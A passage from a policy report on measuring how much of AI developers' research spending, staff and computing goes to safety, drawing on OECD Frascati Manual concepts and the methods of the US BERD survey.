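Published company accounts can cause the same error because they often combine intramural and extramural research in one expense figure, provided the research benefits the company. Adding developers' published figures to the budgets of the nonprofits they fund would count some research twice.

The OECD also separates purchases of research, in which the funder receives the results in return, from transfers such as grants, in which it does not. This split would be useful for safety research because a developer may spend as much on a private test of its own model as on funding independent academics, but the academics' work is more likely to be useful to other companies.

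A safety share is also harder to measure when a company does research in more than one country. If a developer has laboratories in San Francisco and London, each country's total includes only part of its research. The US BERD Survey also collects data on the research that American companies perform abroad, which a worldwide safety share would have to include.

### Headcount and full-time equivalents

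Headcount is the number of people who contribute to R&D, preferably on a fixed date. Full-time equivalents measure how much of their working time they give to it:

**Full-time equivalents = full-time research staff + (research hours of everyone else ÷ normal hours of one full-time employee)**

An engineer who spends 30 percent of a full working year on research counts as 0.3 of a full-time equivalent. One who spends 40 percent of their time on research for half a year counts as 0.2. Nobody can count as more than 1, so a researcher who works 70 hours a week counts no more than a colleague who works 40. The OECD advises statisticians to check whether anyone below 0.1, or about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to include.

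A safety team might have 50 members, of whom 40 do research full time and 10 run monitors. Another 100 engineers, on the teams that train models, might each spend a fifth of their time on safety experiments. In that case, 140 people do safety research, and their work amounts to 60 full-time equivalents.

Adding headcounts also leads to double counting, because each of those 100 engineers belongs in both the safety count and the count for other research. A safety share of staff should therefore use full-time equivalents, which are also a better measure when staff numbers grow rapidly. If a developer's research staff grows steadily from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year while 150 people work full time on safety throughout, the safety share by headcount is 15 percent in January and 7.5 percent in December. By full-time equivalents, it is 10 percent for the year.

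Full-time equivalents are harder to collect. According to NCSES, companies differ in how they count employees, including whether they work on R&D full time or part time, and this is a known source of error. When a redesigned US survey replaced the old one in 2008, the reported number of full-time equivalent scientists and engineers dropped unexpectedly, possibly because the instructions had improved.

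Better records of working time might help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, analysing results or reviewing an AI agent's work. They rate this as moderately feasible. It would raise privacy concerns and miss the time people spend thinking away from their computers. To estimate the share of work that goes to safety, the software would also have to record which project the work was for.

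### Who counts as research staff

The OECD classifies research staff by what they do rather than by job title, degree or seniority. This suits AI companies, where a title such as "member of technical staff" can cover almost anyone who writes code. The three categories are researchers, technicians who work under their guidance, and other supporting staff who do administrative, clerical or craft work directly for research projects. The OECD suggests that junior programmers and data scientists may be technicians, and that people in ethics and compliance roles may be supporting staff if their work is essential to a research project. At a developer with many ethics and compliance roles, safety staff could therefore make up a larger share of all research staff than of researchers.

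The three staff categories exclude people who support research only indirectly. For instance, the pay of a central computer department counts toward the money total, under other current costs, but its employees do not count toward the staff total. AI developers may have many engineers who keep clusters of chips running for the whole company. If a developer has 1,000 research staff, 100 of them in safety, its safety share is 10 percent. Wrongly adding 250 central cluster engineers would lower that share to 8 percent. An engineer who supports one research team does count, so the staff total can depend on how a company organises its infrastructure work.

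### What developers could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. Three cover the inputs discussed here. In the table, "sensitivity" means how much a company might mind others seeing the figure.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount of AI researchers and distribution of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
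| Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of AI R&D spending | High | Moderate |

The ratings are judgements and do not come from a trial with companies. Human resources departments already hold headcounts, and outsiders can estimate some of them from LinkedIn. Much of the sensitivity comes from the performance data, which could include salaries and internal targets. A plain count of full-time equivalents by team would probably be easier to collect and disclose than the rating suggests.

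Developers probably track computing power closely too, because they have to plan and pay for it, but it is hard to sort into categories that mean the same thing at every company. Rivals would also like to see this figure more than any other, because it reveals both a developer's resources and how productively the developer uses them. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing the computing power used for their initial training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for computing power and for the capital share.

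The capital share is the simplest of the three:

**Capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending on labour, computing and everything else × 100**

A rising capital share could mean that AI systems are taking over work from people. It could also mean that the company is running larger experiments, paying more for chips or wasting them.

Chan and colleagues count all computing costs for research as capital, whereas the OECD's Frascati Manual treats rented computing as a current cost. A developer that rents every chip could have a capital share of 75 percent by the first definition while reporting almost no capital expenditure to a statistical office.

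### One budget, three safety shares

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research in a year. Its safety teams have 10 percent of the staff, use 2 percent of the computing power and account for 10 percent of other research costs, and safety researchers cost as much on average as other researchers.

| | Total, in billions of dollars | Safety, in billions of dollars | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
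| Staff | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Computing | 7.5 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| All research | 10.0 | 0.40 | 4% |

The developer could truthfully report a safety share of 10, 4 or 2 percent, depending on the measure. A company that chose its own measure would probably choose staff.

The staff share is the best guide to how much of its staff's attention a developer gives to safety. It is also fairly stable, because chip prices do not affect it directly. But it does not show whether safety researchers have the computing power they need, so a team with many good ideas and no chips to test them would still appear well resourced.

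The computing share is more useful for that, and it is the right figure for checking promises such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge. But like Anthropic's 6 percent, it understates work that needs hardly any computing, such as a careful study of how people misuse a model, which might take five researchers a year.

The money share is the figure to compare with a target for research budgets, such as the one-third that Bengio and co-authors proposed. It is the only one of the three shares that combines all the inputs, but it depends heavily on their relative prices. The 4 percent is an average of the shares for staff, computing and everything else, each weighted by its part of the budget, which is 75 percent for computing.

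With this weighting, safety's share of spending can fall even when its share of each input stays the same. If the developer doubled its computing to $15 billion the next year and gave safety the same 2 percent of it, safety spending would rise from $400 million to $550 million, but its share of total spending would fall from 4 percent to 3.1 percent. This is because computing, the input where safety's share is smallest, would make up more of the total.

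None of these figures includes research by outsiders. If the developer also gave $100 million to outside safety researchers, its intramural safety share would still be 4 percent. Adding the grants to both safety spending and the total would raise the share to about 5 percent.

Calculated separately, the capital share in this example is 37.5 percent for safety research and about 77 percent for all other research. A gap like this might mean that safety questions need more human judgement, or that safety researchers cannot get enough chips. Asking how many of the safety researchers' computing requests the company turned down would help distinguish between these explanations.

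### When agents do more of the work

AI agents do not count as staff, because full-time equivalents measure people's working hours. The agents' work therefore appears only in the computing bill.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff, 100 of them in safety, and AI agents double the output of the other 900 but don't increase the safety team's. Safety's share of staff is still 10 percent, but its share of the work, counting the agents' work as equivalent staff, has fallen to about 5 percent (100 out of 1,900). The staff figure would not show this change, even though people worry that automated AI research might speed up capabilities and not safety.

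A fall in headcount is not a reliable sign of automation because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it could reflect changes in funding or strategy. They also expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high, or even rise, as long as research still needs people for something, such as setting its overall direction. A company's staff figures could therefore look normal even if agents were doing most of its experiments.

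Measuring how computing power is used captures more of this work. Chan and colleagues would divide it into evaluation, experiments, serving customers, several stages of training, and "internal inference", which includes the computing that a company's own coding and research agents use. They suggest that one automatic classifier could label the jobs on a cluster and another could label agents' logs. Their categories do not separate safety from other research, but the same logs could record which project each agent worked on. The company could then give the agent's computing the same classification as the project, safety or not, though work that serves both safety and capability would need its own rule.

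Computing power is still an imperfect substitute for hours of work as a measure of research. If a new model can run the same safety experiments with half the computing power, the safety team's use of chips falls even though it does as much research. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because a developer that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity, while a smaller company that buys access to the same model also pays the seller's profit margin. The same experiment can therefore cost them quite different amounts.

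## Separating safety research from other AI research

A company that has added up its research spending still needs a rule for deciding how much of it went to safety. Statistical offices have long divided business research into categories, but none of the standard categories matches AI safety. Some expensive work serves both safety and capability, and the choice of rule for counting it can more than triple the share of a developer's research spending classed as safety.

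### Four ways to divide research

The Frascati Manual discusses four ways to classify R&D that might separate safety research from other AI research. The last column of the table shows where a study of how models deceive their users would probably fall under each.

| Breakdown | What decides the category | OECD advice for business surveys | Study of deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of research | Content of the work | No recommendation | Computer and information sciences |
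| Industry served | Product or industry that will use the results | Strongly suggested | Software or computer services |
| Socio-economic objective | Purpose, such as health or defence | No recommendation | No obvious category |
| Technology area | Technology involved | Guidelines for a few technologies, such as biotechnology | AI |

The OECD's classification by field groups research projects whose content is similar enough. Statisticians can judge similarity by comparing the knowledge the projects draw on, the problems they study, their methods, the professions involved and the areas of application. The classification has six broad fields and 42 narrower ones. Four of the narrower fields cover biotechnology (environmental, industrial, medical and agricultural), but only one covers computer and information sciences, so a project to stop a model from deceiving people falls in the same field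 as a project to make it write better code.

Other safety research would be classified under different fields. A study of why people trust chatbots belongs to psychology and cognitive sciences, and a study of who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes belongs to law. Any combination of fields that covered safety research would also include much other work.

The OECD expects to keep revising its list of research fields as new ones emerge, so AI safety could one day have its own entry. Companies might still struggle to use it, because they seldom keep project records by field and their development work tends to mix several fields. Only a few countries ask businesses to break down their R&D by field.

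For companies, asking which industry the research serves works better. The OECD recommends classifying every company by its main economic activity, but a wholesaler that also makes some of its goods may do all its research on manufacturing. Similarly, a company that earns most of its money from advertising may spend most of its research budget on AI. A survey can classify research by the product that will contain the results or by the industry that will use them. Research to make a medical chatbot safer would count as software under the first definition and health care under the second. Neither definition helps separate safety research from capability research, because both usually end up in the same product.

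In principle, the OECD also wants companies to leave capital spending out of this breakdown and distribute only their current costs by industry served, because only current research can be linked to expected results. Applied to safety, this rule would distort comparisons between developers that rent chips and developers that buy them. In the earlier example of two developers with identical research, safety would make up 6 percent of current costs at the one that rents its chips and 10 percent at the one that owns them.

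Socio-economic objectives are the closest fit for measuring safety research, because they record what the research is for. The Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification has separate lists for type of activity, field and socio-economic objective. Two interpretability studies could therefore share a field but have different objectives, if one aims to detect deception and the other to make a model cheaper to run.

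The Australian and New Zealand system defines the purpose of research as the one the researcher perceives. At a company, the manager who approved the budget may have a different purpose. A researcher might study a model's internal workings to learn whether it can hide its intentions, while the manager hopes the work will reduce customer complaints. A survey would have to specify whose purpose counts, and the stated reason for approving the project is probably the easiest to check.

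Few countries ask companies about the objectives of their research, and the OECD thinks businesses are unlikely to see their research in those terms. AI developers seem more likely to, since several have teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names. The OECD also sees a case for collecting this information where a government has policies to steer business research, as some do for health, energy or defence. A government that wanted more AI safety research would have the same reason to ask, though the OECD warns that such figures are hard to compare between countries.

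The breakdown by technology is most developed for biotechnology, for which the OECD has had guidelines since 2005. It has since started a similar project for nanotechnology. Although AI safety also concerns a single technology, a survey question about that technology alone would not separate safety research from capability research, because both use the same models, chips and methods. A safety question would have to combine the technology with a purpose. Data users already want figures for similar combinations, such as low-carbon technology, but the OECD has no general guidelines for them. It advises statisticians to work out definitions with policy makers, data users and subject experts.

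### How the US survey picks out software

The US BERD Survey lets companies count the same research project in more than one category. It asks what percentage of their research was for "software products or software embedded in other projects or products" (wording as reproduced by the OECD). The instructions tell companies to include the total cost of any research project with software applications, even if it also has other applications. According to the instructions, the answers to this question and the next three could therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

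Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million on research for a robot arm, including $5 million on the arm's software. The manufacturer would count the whole $100 million as software research. If it also reported AI research this way, it would count that $100 million again as AI research.

The survey's figure of nearly 43 percent for software in 2021 is therefore the share of research spending in projects that involve software. The share that companies spent on developing software must be smaller. In its model question, the OECD asks how much research spending "corresponds to work on new software (and database) development". For the robot arm, that wording suggests an answer of $5 million, so two reasonable questions about software research could produce answers that differ by a factor of 20.

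There are good reasons to let categories overlap. Bioinformatics belongs to both computer science and medicine, but a company that classifies its research by field has to pick one. Classifying research by industry misses much of the software research at carmakers and drug companies. When the US survey asked about software directly, finance and real estate were among the industries with high shares.

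Full counting works well for measuring how widely a technology features in research. It works less well for a safety share, because most readers would take that to be one part of a whole. If they are told that 14 percent of a developer's research is for safety, they will assume the other 86 percent is for something else.

### The official figures for AI research

The US survey also estimates AI research. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* gives a 2022 estimate of $37.0 billion, from about 3,960 companies. The table below adds NCSES's figures for 2020 and 2021. The 2023 AI figure comes from NCSES's *Executive Summary*, and the total for that year comes from NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

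| Year | All business R&D, in billions of dollars | AI R&D, in billions of dollars | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 537.6 | 20.6 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 602.5 | 28.9 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 691.5 | 37.0 | 5.4% |
| 2023 | 722 | 65 | 9.0% |

The AI totals for 2020, 2021 and 2022 carry the flag "i", which means more than half of each estimate comes from imputation and reweighting to account for companies that did not respond. Companies' own usable answers therefore account for less than $18.5 billion of the $37.0 billion estimated for 2022. The 2022 total for all research does not carry this flag. Companies probably find it easier to report their total research spending than how much of it involved AI.

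Two other flags appear in the detailed figures. An "r" marks an estimate whose relative standard error is above 50 percent, so an estimate of $10 million with this flag has a standard error of more than $5 million. Where the earlier flag also applies, NCSES prints only the "r", because it indicates lower quality. A "D" replaces a figure that could reveal an individual company's operations, as with the 2022 figure for AI research by online retailers.

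The estimate for AI rose by about 76 percent between 2022 and 2023, while all business research rose by 4.4 percent. Much of the increase is probably real, since the AI boom was under way. But because so much of the 2022 figure was imputed, some of the increase could reflect better answers or a greater willingness to call a project AI. The survey also changed for 2023, and some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. This lowered the total, which should have worked against an increase, and made it less comparable with earlier years.

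These totals would be a poor denominator for calculating the share of frontier developers' AI research that goes to safety, because they cover many other companies. In 2022 they included $5.1 billion from makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, $1.2 billion from aerospace companies and $135 million from makers of farm machinery. Research on a tractor that recognises weeds is AI research, but it is irrelevant to how much of OpenAI's research is on safety.

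Spending on AI research is concentrated in companies that a survey can find. According to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, among companies with at least ten employees, those with 250 or more made up only 12 percent of the companies doing or funding AI research in 2021 but performed 89 percent of it. In 2022, about 40 companies with at least 25,000 employees accounted for almost half. But a frontier developer can have far fewer than 25,000 employees, so a survey of AI safety research should not choose its respondents by number of employees.

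To answer a survey question about safety research, companies would have to estimate what share of their research is on AI, and then what share of that is on safety. If they struggle with the first estimate, many would probably struggle more with the second. Specialised AI developers are a partial exception, because nearly all their research is on AI and they could skip the first estimate.

### A question about environmental protection

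The US survey's closest item to a safety question is on environmental protection. In odd-numbered years, NCSES collects figures on research in five application areas: agriculture, defence, energy, environmental protection, and health or medicine. Research in many fields can serve environmental protection, so the figure could include both a chemist's work on cleaner exhaust and a programmer's work on leak detection.

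A company answering this item faces much the same difficulty as an AI developer would. Suppose a carmaker develops a lighter body that reduces emissions and also makes the car faster. Without an allocation rule, the company could justify reporting all, part or none of the cost as environmental research.

The item shows that a statistical office can include a protective purpose alongside commercial and military purposes in a large business survey. It is weaker evidence that companies can answer accurately, since they could interpret "environmental protection" in quite different ways.

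NCSES asks about application areas only every other year to reduce the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. Two years would be a long gap for AI safety, given how much the estimate of AI research changed between 2022 and 2023. The burden would also matter less in a survey of a few large developers, since answering one more question a year is little work for them.

### Definitions of AI safety research

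The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses an unusually detailed definition to count published articles on AI safety. It defines AI safety research as work that tries to make systems do their intended job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO staff labelled a set of articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds, then built a classifier to apply it to English-language AI papers.

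The definition normally includes research on:

- robustness, such as how a system copes with malicious or unfamiliar inputs;
- explainability, and the monitoring and control of AI systems;
- alignment with human values and intentions;
- unwanted bias;
- testing and evaluation in the places where people use a system;
- training for users and developers, and some aspects of governance.

ETO normally excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI to solve safety problems that exist without it, such as crime. Research on side effects counts only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a study of whether widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count, although many people would consider that a safety question.

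Half of this definition concerns whether a system works. A speech recogniser that fails in noisy rooms does not perform its intended function, so research on making it cope with noise counts as robustness. ETO excludes research that improves accuracy in general, but a company could truthfully describe many accuracy projects as robustness projects. ETO calls the definition broad by design and presents its counts as estimates.

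Gan uses a much shorter definition, in which safety research makes a developer's models less likely to cause harm, while capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. The harm in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Research on racial bias in credit scoring would count as safety research under ETO's definition but would do little to prevent that loss of control. ETO's definition suits a map of a varied academic literature, and Gan's suits a model of catastrophic risk. However, a developer that chose between them could change the share of its research that counts as safety without changing the research itself.

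Anthropic's measurement narrows its own definition in practice by excluding work that serves both safety and capability. This exclusion makes the figure easier to defend but harder to compare with a count based on ETO's definition, which does not exclude such work.

The definition of AI can also affect the share of AI research that counts as safety research. ETO uses an older OECD definition, in which an AI system produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD added "content" to these outputs in 2023, which fits chatbots and image generators better. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, instead defines AI by listing technologies such as text mining and speech recognition. A broad list counts more work on ordinary software as AI research, which lowers the safety share.

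A narrower list than ETO's would probably work best for a survey of frontier developers, with separate lines for loss of control, misuse, and reliability or bias so that readers can add up the ones they care about. ETO's instruction to exclude an article when its relevance is unclear is also worth borrowing, because it gives a cautious figure and makes companies explain what they include.

### Research that serves both aims

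Training with human feedback is probably the clearest example of dual-purpose work. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The main model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if people prefer refusals, and to write better code if they prefer code that runs correctly.

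A single training run can teach both lessons, using the same staff, second model and chips. Research on this method could count as alignment under ETO's definition, but ETO also says that articles are less likely to qualify if they stress better benchmark scores as evidence of their value. Two papers about the same training run could therefore be classified differently, depending on which results the researchers emphasised.

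Interpretability poses a different problem, because its results may find a second use later. A team might develop a way to detect deception inside a model, and a year later a colleague might use it to find out why the model makes mistakes in arithmetic. The project had only one aim when the company filled in its survey for the first year, so statisticians who classify research by purpose can count it as safety research without revising the figure later. Classifying it by effect would require them to predict what others will do with the results, or keep revising old figures.

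Even correctly labelled safety research can thus advance capability, a point for which Gan cites the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan first assumes that each unit of computing power goes to exactly one use (capability research, safety research or customers), then adds cases in which safety work spills over into capability. Without spillovers, fixing a developer's safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the cases Gan tests. Spillovers matter more because they change that downside, so learning about them changes what a regulator can reasonably require.

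This is an argument for recording capability benefits, but a weak one for no longer counting the work as safety research. If any capability benefit disqualified a project, developers couldn't count work on a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably, even though such a method is valuable for safety partly because companies want to use it.

Nearly every improvement in a model reduces some kind of error, and errors can cause harm, so a developer could present most of its research as safety research. Dean and Larsen's rule avoids this by counting all such work as capability research, but it undercounts safety research. It seems better for a survey to classify projects by their aims when they begin and to ask separately about known capability benefits.

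### Three rules for a billion-dollar training run

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research. Of this, $400 million is clearly for safety, and another $1 billion pays for a training run meant to make a model both safer and more capable. The developer could classify the run by its main purpose, in this case capability. It could also split the cost equally between safety and capability, or follow the US survey's approach to software and count the full cost under both.

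| Rule | Safety spending, in billions of dollars | Safety share | Share for everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 0.4 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Equal split | 0.9 | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| Full cost under both | 1.4 | 14% | 96% | 110% |

All three figures describe the same research, but it would fall far short of a 10 percent target under the main-purpose rule, nearly meet it with an equal split, and easily exceed it with full counting.

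**Main purpose.** Classing each project by its main purpose makes the shares add up to 100 percent, and a reviewer can check the answer against the documents the company wrote when it approved the project. But the rule counts either all of a project's spending as safety research or none of it. If the developer decided that the run was mainly for safety, its safety share would rise from 4 to 14 percent. The result also depends on how the company divides its work into projects. If it recorded the run as ten projects of $100 million each and classed three of them as mainly for safety, its share would be 7 percent.

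Splitting a project's cost equally between safety and other AI research avoids arguments about which aim is the main one and keeps the sum at 100 percent. But half is an arbitrary fraction, and a project with a token safety component would get the same split as one with two equal aims. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to add a small safety experiment to every large run.

**Full counting** requires only a decision about whether a project has any safety aim, so it might be the easiest of the three rules for two companies with similar projects to apply in the same way. It is also the most open to gaming, because even the smallest safety component lets a company count the project's whole cost. The resulting safety share can't be used in a model like Gan's, in which the shares for different uses must add up to 100 percent.

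Bundling separate projects into one can easily distort the results of all three rules. Suppose the $1 billion in the example consists of a $990 million run purely for capability and a separate $10 million safety experiment on the resulting model. Recorded as two projects, they bring safety spending to $410 million, or 4.1 percent of the total. Recording them as one project lowers that share to 4 percent under the main-purpose rule, but raises it to 9 percent under the equal split and 14 percent under full counting.

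Outsiders would find such bundling hard to detect. Gan points out that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. An auditor could confirm from computing records that a $1 billion run took place, but would need internal documents to judge its purpose.

A company could try to measure the split instead of assuming it is equal. If a fifth of the training examples concerned safety, it could assign a fifth of the cost to safety, for a share of 6 percent. This is more informative than always using half, but a training example can teach a model several things, and a few examples may matter more than thousands of others. Accountants have a similar problem when they divide the cost of a sheep's feed between wool and meat, since no particular part of the feed went into the wool.

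Another option is to count only the additional cost of the safety aim, just as the manual counts only the additional cost of the experiment as research in a first-of-a-kind nuclear power station. If the developer would have paid $950 million for the run without its safety aim, the additional cost of safety is $50 million and the share is 4.5 percent. This rule works well for bundled work, because the $10 million experiment costs $10 million however the company records it. But it depends on an estimate of what the company would otherwise have done, which is hard for outsiders to check. It can also leave most of the cost unassigned. If the run would have cost $900 million without its capability aim, the additional cost of capability is $100 million, and the remaining $850 million can't be assigned to either aim alone.

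The main-purpose rule is the best of the three if a survey must publish a single percentage. Developers would find it fairly hard to inflate their figures by adding token safety work to other projects, and the rule understates safety research when most mixed projects are mainly commercial. A survey could avoid choosing a rule by asking developers to report mixed work on a separate line. The developer in the example would then report 4 percent for research clearly aimed at safety, 10 percent for research with both aims and 86 percent for everything else, and readers could apply the rule they preferred.

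A company could game a separate line for mixed work by moving ordinary capability projects into it. This would be harder if each project needed a safety aim written before it began, with a budget and a named person responsible. The line would still make a figure such as Anthropic's 6 percent much easier to interpret, because the mixed work that figure excludes could be 1 percent of the company's research computing or 30 percent.

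## How statistical offices collect figures from companies

A separate line for mixed work would help only if developers filled it in. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure voluntarily, and four of the nine developers the Future of Life Institute approached did not return its questionnaire. Statistical offices can usually require companies to answer, and they have procedures for handling late, poor or missing answers.

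The US BERD Survey is a well-documented example. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*, the bureau ended the survey after the 2024 survey year and moved its questions to the Annual Business Survey, which also covers innovation and business owners. The fullest account of the old survey is of the 2023 cycle.

### The duty to answer

Two federal laws, from 1950 and 2010, make NCSES responsible for collecting research statistics. The Census Bureau collects them under Title 13 of the US Code, which requires companies to respond and the bureau to keep their answers confidential. Response to the merged survey is also mandatory, and the Department of Commerce expects 230,000 respondents, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

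The duty to respond covers the whole survey, so a question about AI safety research would be as compulsory as one about salaries. The Office of Management and Budget, which vets federal surveys, would have to approve the question, but Congress probably wouldn't need to pass a new law. NCSES added questions on AI research to the 2018 survey under existing law.

Even so, 28 percent of the companies surveyed for 2023 did not respond, and another 1 percent gave too little information to count, according to NCSES. Title 13 sets a fine of up to $500 for refusing. A later general law on fines may allow more, but the amount would still be trivial for a frontier developer.

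A company counted as a respondent if it gave a positive figure for at least one key item, such as its sales, employees or research expense. A developer could therefore leave a safety question blank and still appear among the 71 percent that responded.

### From a register to a sample

The Census Bureau can survey only the companies in its Business Register, which it compiles from tax returns, the economic census and its other surveys. For 2023, the register yielded 1,157,000 for-profit companies with at least ten employees in the industries the survey covers. Few of them do any research, so NCSES divides them into two groups and samples one much more heavily.

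| Group | Companies on the list | Companies selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to do research | 32,000 | 21,000 | about 66% |
| Research activity unknown | 1,125,000 | 25,000 | about 2% |

Companies that do a lot of research, or have very large payrolls, are certain to be in the sample. For most others, the chance of selection rises with size. NCSES measures size by research spending if earlier surveys, financial databases or tax records contain a figure from the last five years, and by payroll if they don't.

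Each selected company then gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A company with a 5 percent chance has a weight of 20, so it represents itself and 19 others. Companies certain to be selected have a weight of 1 and represent only themselves.

Payroll is a poor guide to the size of an AI developer. A start-up with 30 employees might spend $400 million on rented chips and still have the payroll of a small consulting firm. If NCSES had no research history for the company, it might give it a 4 percent chance of selection, the lowest it allows for companies in computer systems design. If NCSES then selected the company, it would multiply the spending by 25, and the $400 million would enter the total as $10 billion. An analyst would probably notice that error. If NCSES didn't select the company, the sample would include none of its spending, and nobody would have a reason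 to notice the omission.

The sample gives a very precise estimate of the national total, with a relative standard error of 0.27 percent in 2023. That figure covers only the error from surveying some companies instead of all of them, not mistakes in what the companies report.

### One coordinator, several departments

Each company receives one questionnaire, addressed to a single coordinator. The seven sections of the 2023 form covered the company itself, research it paid for, research others paid for, assets, research management and strategy, staff, and tax. The sections match how companies divide up knowledge internally, so the coordinator can send the staff section to personnel and the money sections to accounting. The bureau supplies spreadsheets for collecting the answers and a tool for combining them.

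No single department would be able to fully answer a question about safety research. Accountants know what the company paid for chips, and the engineers who run the clusters know which teams used them, but only a research manager can say which projects were for safety. The question would therefore fit best in the research management section. A coordinator short of time might still accept a percentage guessed by someone in finance.

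Answering the survey takes companies a modest amount of work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement Part A* estimates that a company that does no research needs half an hour, while one that does more than $1 million of research with its own funds and more than $1 million with funds from others needs 18 hours. Those 18 hours cost $786 at the $43.65 hourly wage the bureau assumes for an accountant. The government spends about $6 million a year on the survey. Neither cost is a serious reason not to ask a few AI developers for more detail.

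Some companies with decentralised records have several operating units answer separately, which makes the figures easier to find but can make them less consistent. To prepare for the merger, the U.S. Census Bureau and NCSES's *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026) drew on interviews in which respondents described answering the same question differently from year to year. Parts of one organisation could also interpret it differently in the same year. An AI developer would have this problem from the start if its product and research divisions each decided what "safety" meant.

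### Checking answers and filling gaps

Several hundred automated checks run on the returns. About two thirds test for faulty arithmetic or contradictory answers, and the rest flag unusual figures for an analyst. The arithmetic and consistency checks would catch a company that reports 80 safety researchers but only 60 research staff. They can miss a company that describes an ordinary coding project as safety research, because its figures may still add up.

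Analysts also use what they know about an industry to spot reporting mistakes. They found that some contract research organisations and federal contractors had reported little or no research because these companies recorded work for customers as a cost of sales. Analysts asked the largest of them to resubmit their forms. A firm that develops new safety tests for AI developers could easily make the same mistake.

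When a company leaves an item blank, analysts may take the figure from its website or annual report, especially if the company is large. Otherwise a computer program estimates it, often from a ratio. Suppose a developer reported $2 billion in research spending last year, including $80 million for safety, and this year reports $3 billion but skips the safety question. Applying last year's ratio gives $120 million for safety. This calculation keeps the safety share at 4 percent, so it can't show whether the share has changed, which is what most readers would want to know.

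If a company has no answer from last year, the program can estimate the missing figure using ratios from similar companies. This is reasonable for one of 500 engineering firms, but for one of five AI developers the estimate would be based on its rivals' behaviour and would make the company look average.

When a company sends nothing usable, NCSES normally increases the weights of similar companies that did respond. If four developers have equal research budgets and one refuses, each of the other three is given a weight of four thirds. If those three each spend $100 million on safety, the estimated total is $400 million. If the fourth actually spent $20 million, the true total is $320 million, so the estimate is 25 percent too high. This error would probably not be random, because developers that do little safety research may well be the least inclined to answer.

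Large companies respond more often than small ones. Weighted by size, respondents covered 94 percent of the companies known to do research in 2023. However, only about 70 percent of the final research total came from reported data or data of equivalent quality, and the rest came from imputation and reweighting.

### Twenty-two months to publication

NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey 2023* is dated 30 September 2025, 21 months after the end of the year it covers. The 2021 figures also took 21 months (NCSES 2023). The next release appeared on schedule on 29 October 2026. In it, NCSES put business research in the United States at $765 billion in 2024, up 6 percent.

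The U.S. Census Bureau's *About BERD* gives the mailing date for that last cycle, and the bureau's timetable in the supporting statement covers most of the period after that. The two middle rows show planned dates.

| Stage of the 2024 survey | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the mailing | January to 26 March 2025 | 3 months |
| Collection and review of companies' answers | March to December 2025 | 9 months |
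| Review of totals and tables, delivery to NCSES | January to June 2026 | 6 months |
| Final preparation and release | July to 29 October 2026 | 4 months |

Companies' answers were due on 1 May 2025, so the statistical office spent most of the collection period on late answers and corrections. An office surveying only a few AI developers could handle these much faster.

The merged survey may not be any quicker. The bureau planned to mail it in May 2026 and keep it open until 31 December, which shortens collection from about ten months to seven but does not change the closing date. The Annual Business Survey has also been slower in the past. NCSES (2026) released that survey's results for 2023 on 17 August 2026, more than 31 months after the end of that year.

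### Other countries and the OECD's model questions

China published its 2025 figures on 16 October 2026, two weeks before the United States published those for 2024. *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the bulletin from China's statistical office (国家统计局), puts national R&D spending at 3.93 trillion yuan, 77 percent of it for R&D performed by companies. The office surveys all larger companies in industry and in services such as software, and samples smaller ones. A statistical office can therefore cover a very large economy within ten months of the end of the year.

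The UK's Office for National Statistics runs an annual business survey that companies must answer under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947. For many years it published first figures the following November. It later had to revise its totals because the sample had missed many small companies.

The EU's 2019 regulation on European business statistics requires member states to deliver figures on research spending and staff, but leaves them considerable freedom over whether to use surveys, administrative records or other sources. Preliminary figures are due 10 months after the end of the year and final ones after 18 months. National law determines whether a company faces a penalty for ignoring its national statistical office.

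None of the figures the EU regulation requires separates AI research, and China's bulletin divides research by type, performer, industry and region but not by technology. The United States is still the clearest case of a country that asks companies directly about AI research. Australia's classification of research fields has included a group for artificial intelligence since 2020, so a survey that collected figures by group could produce an AI figure without a special question.

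*Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual* (Galindo-Rueda and López-Bassols, 2022) proposes reference items for business surveys, which national statistical offices may adopt or adapt instead of writing their own from scratch. The manual supplies the concepts, and the reference items turn them into questions that a company can answer. The wording matters because two reasonable questions about the software in a robot arm can produce answers that differ by a factor of 20.

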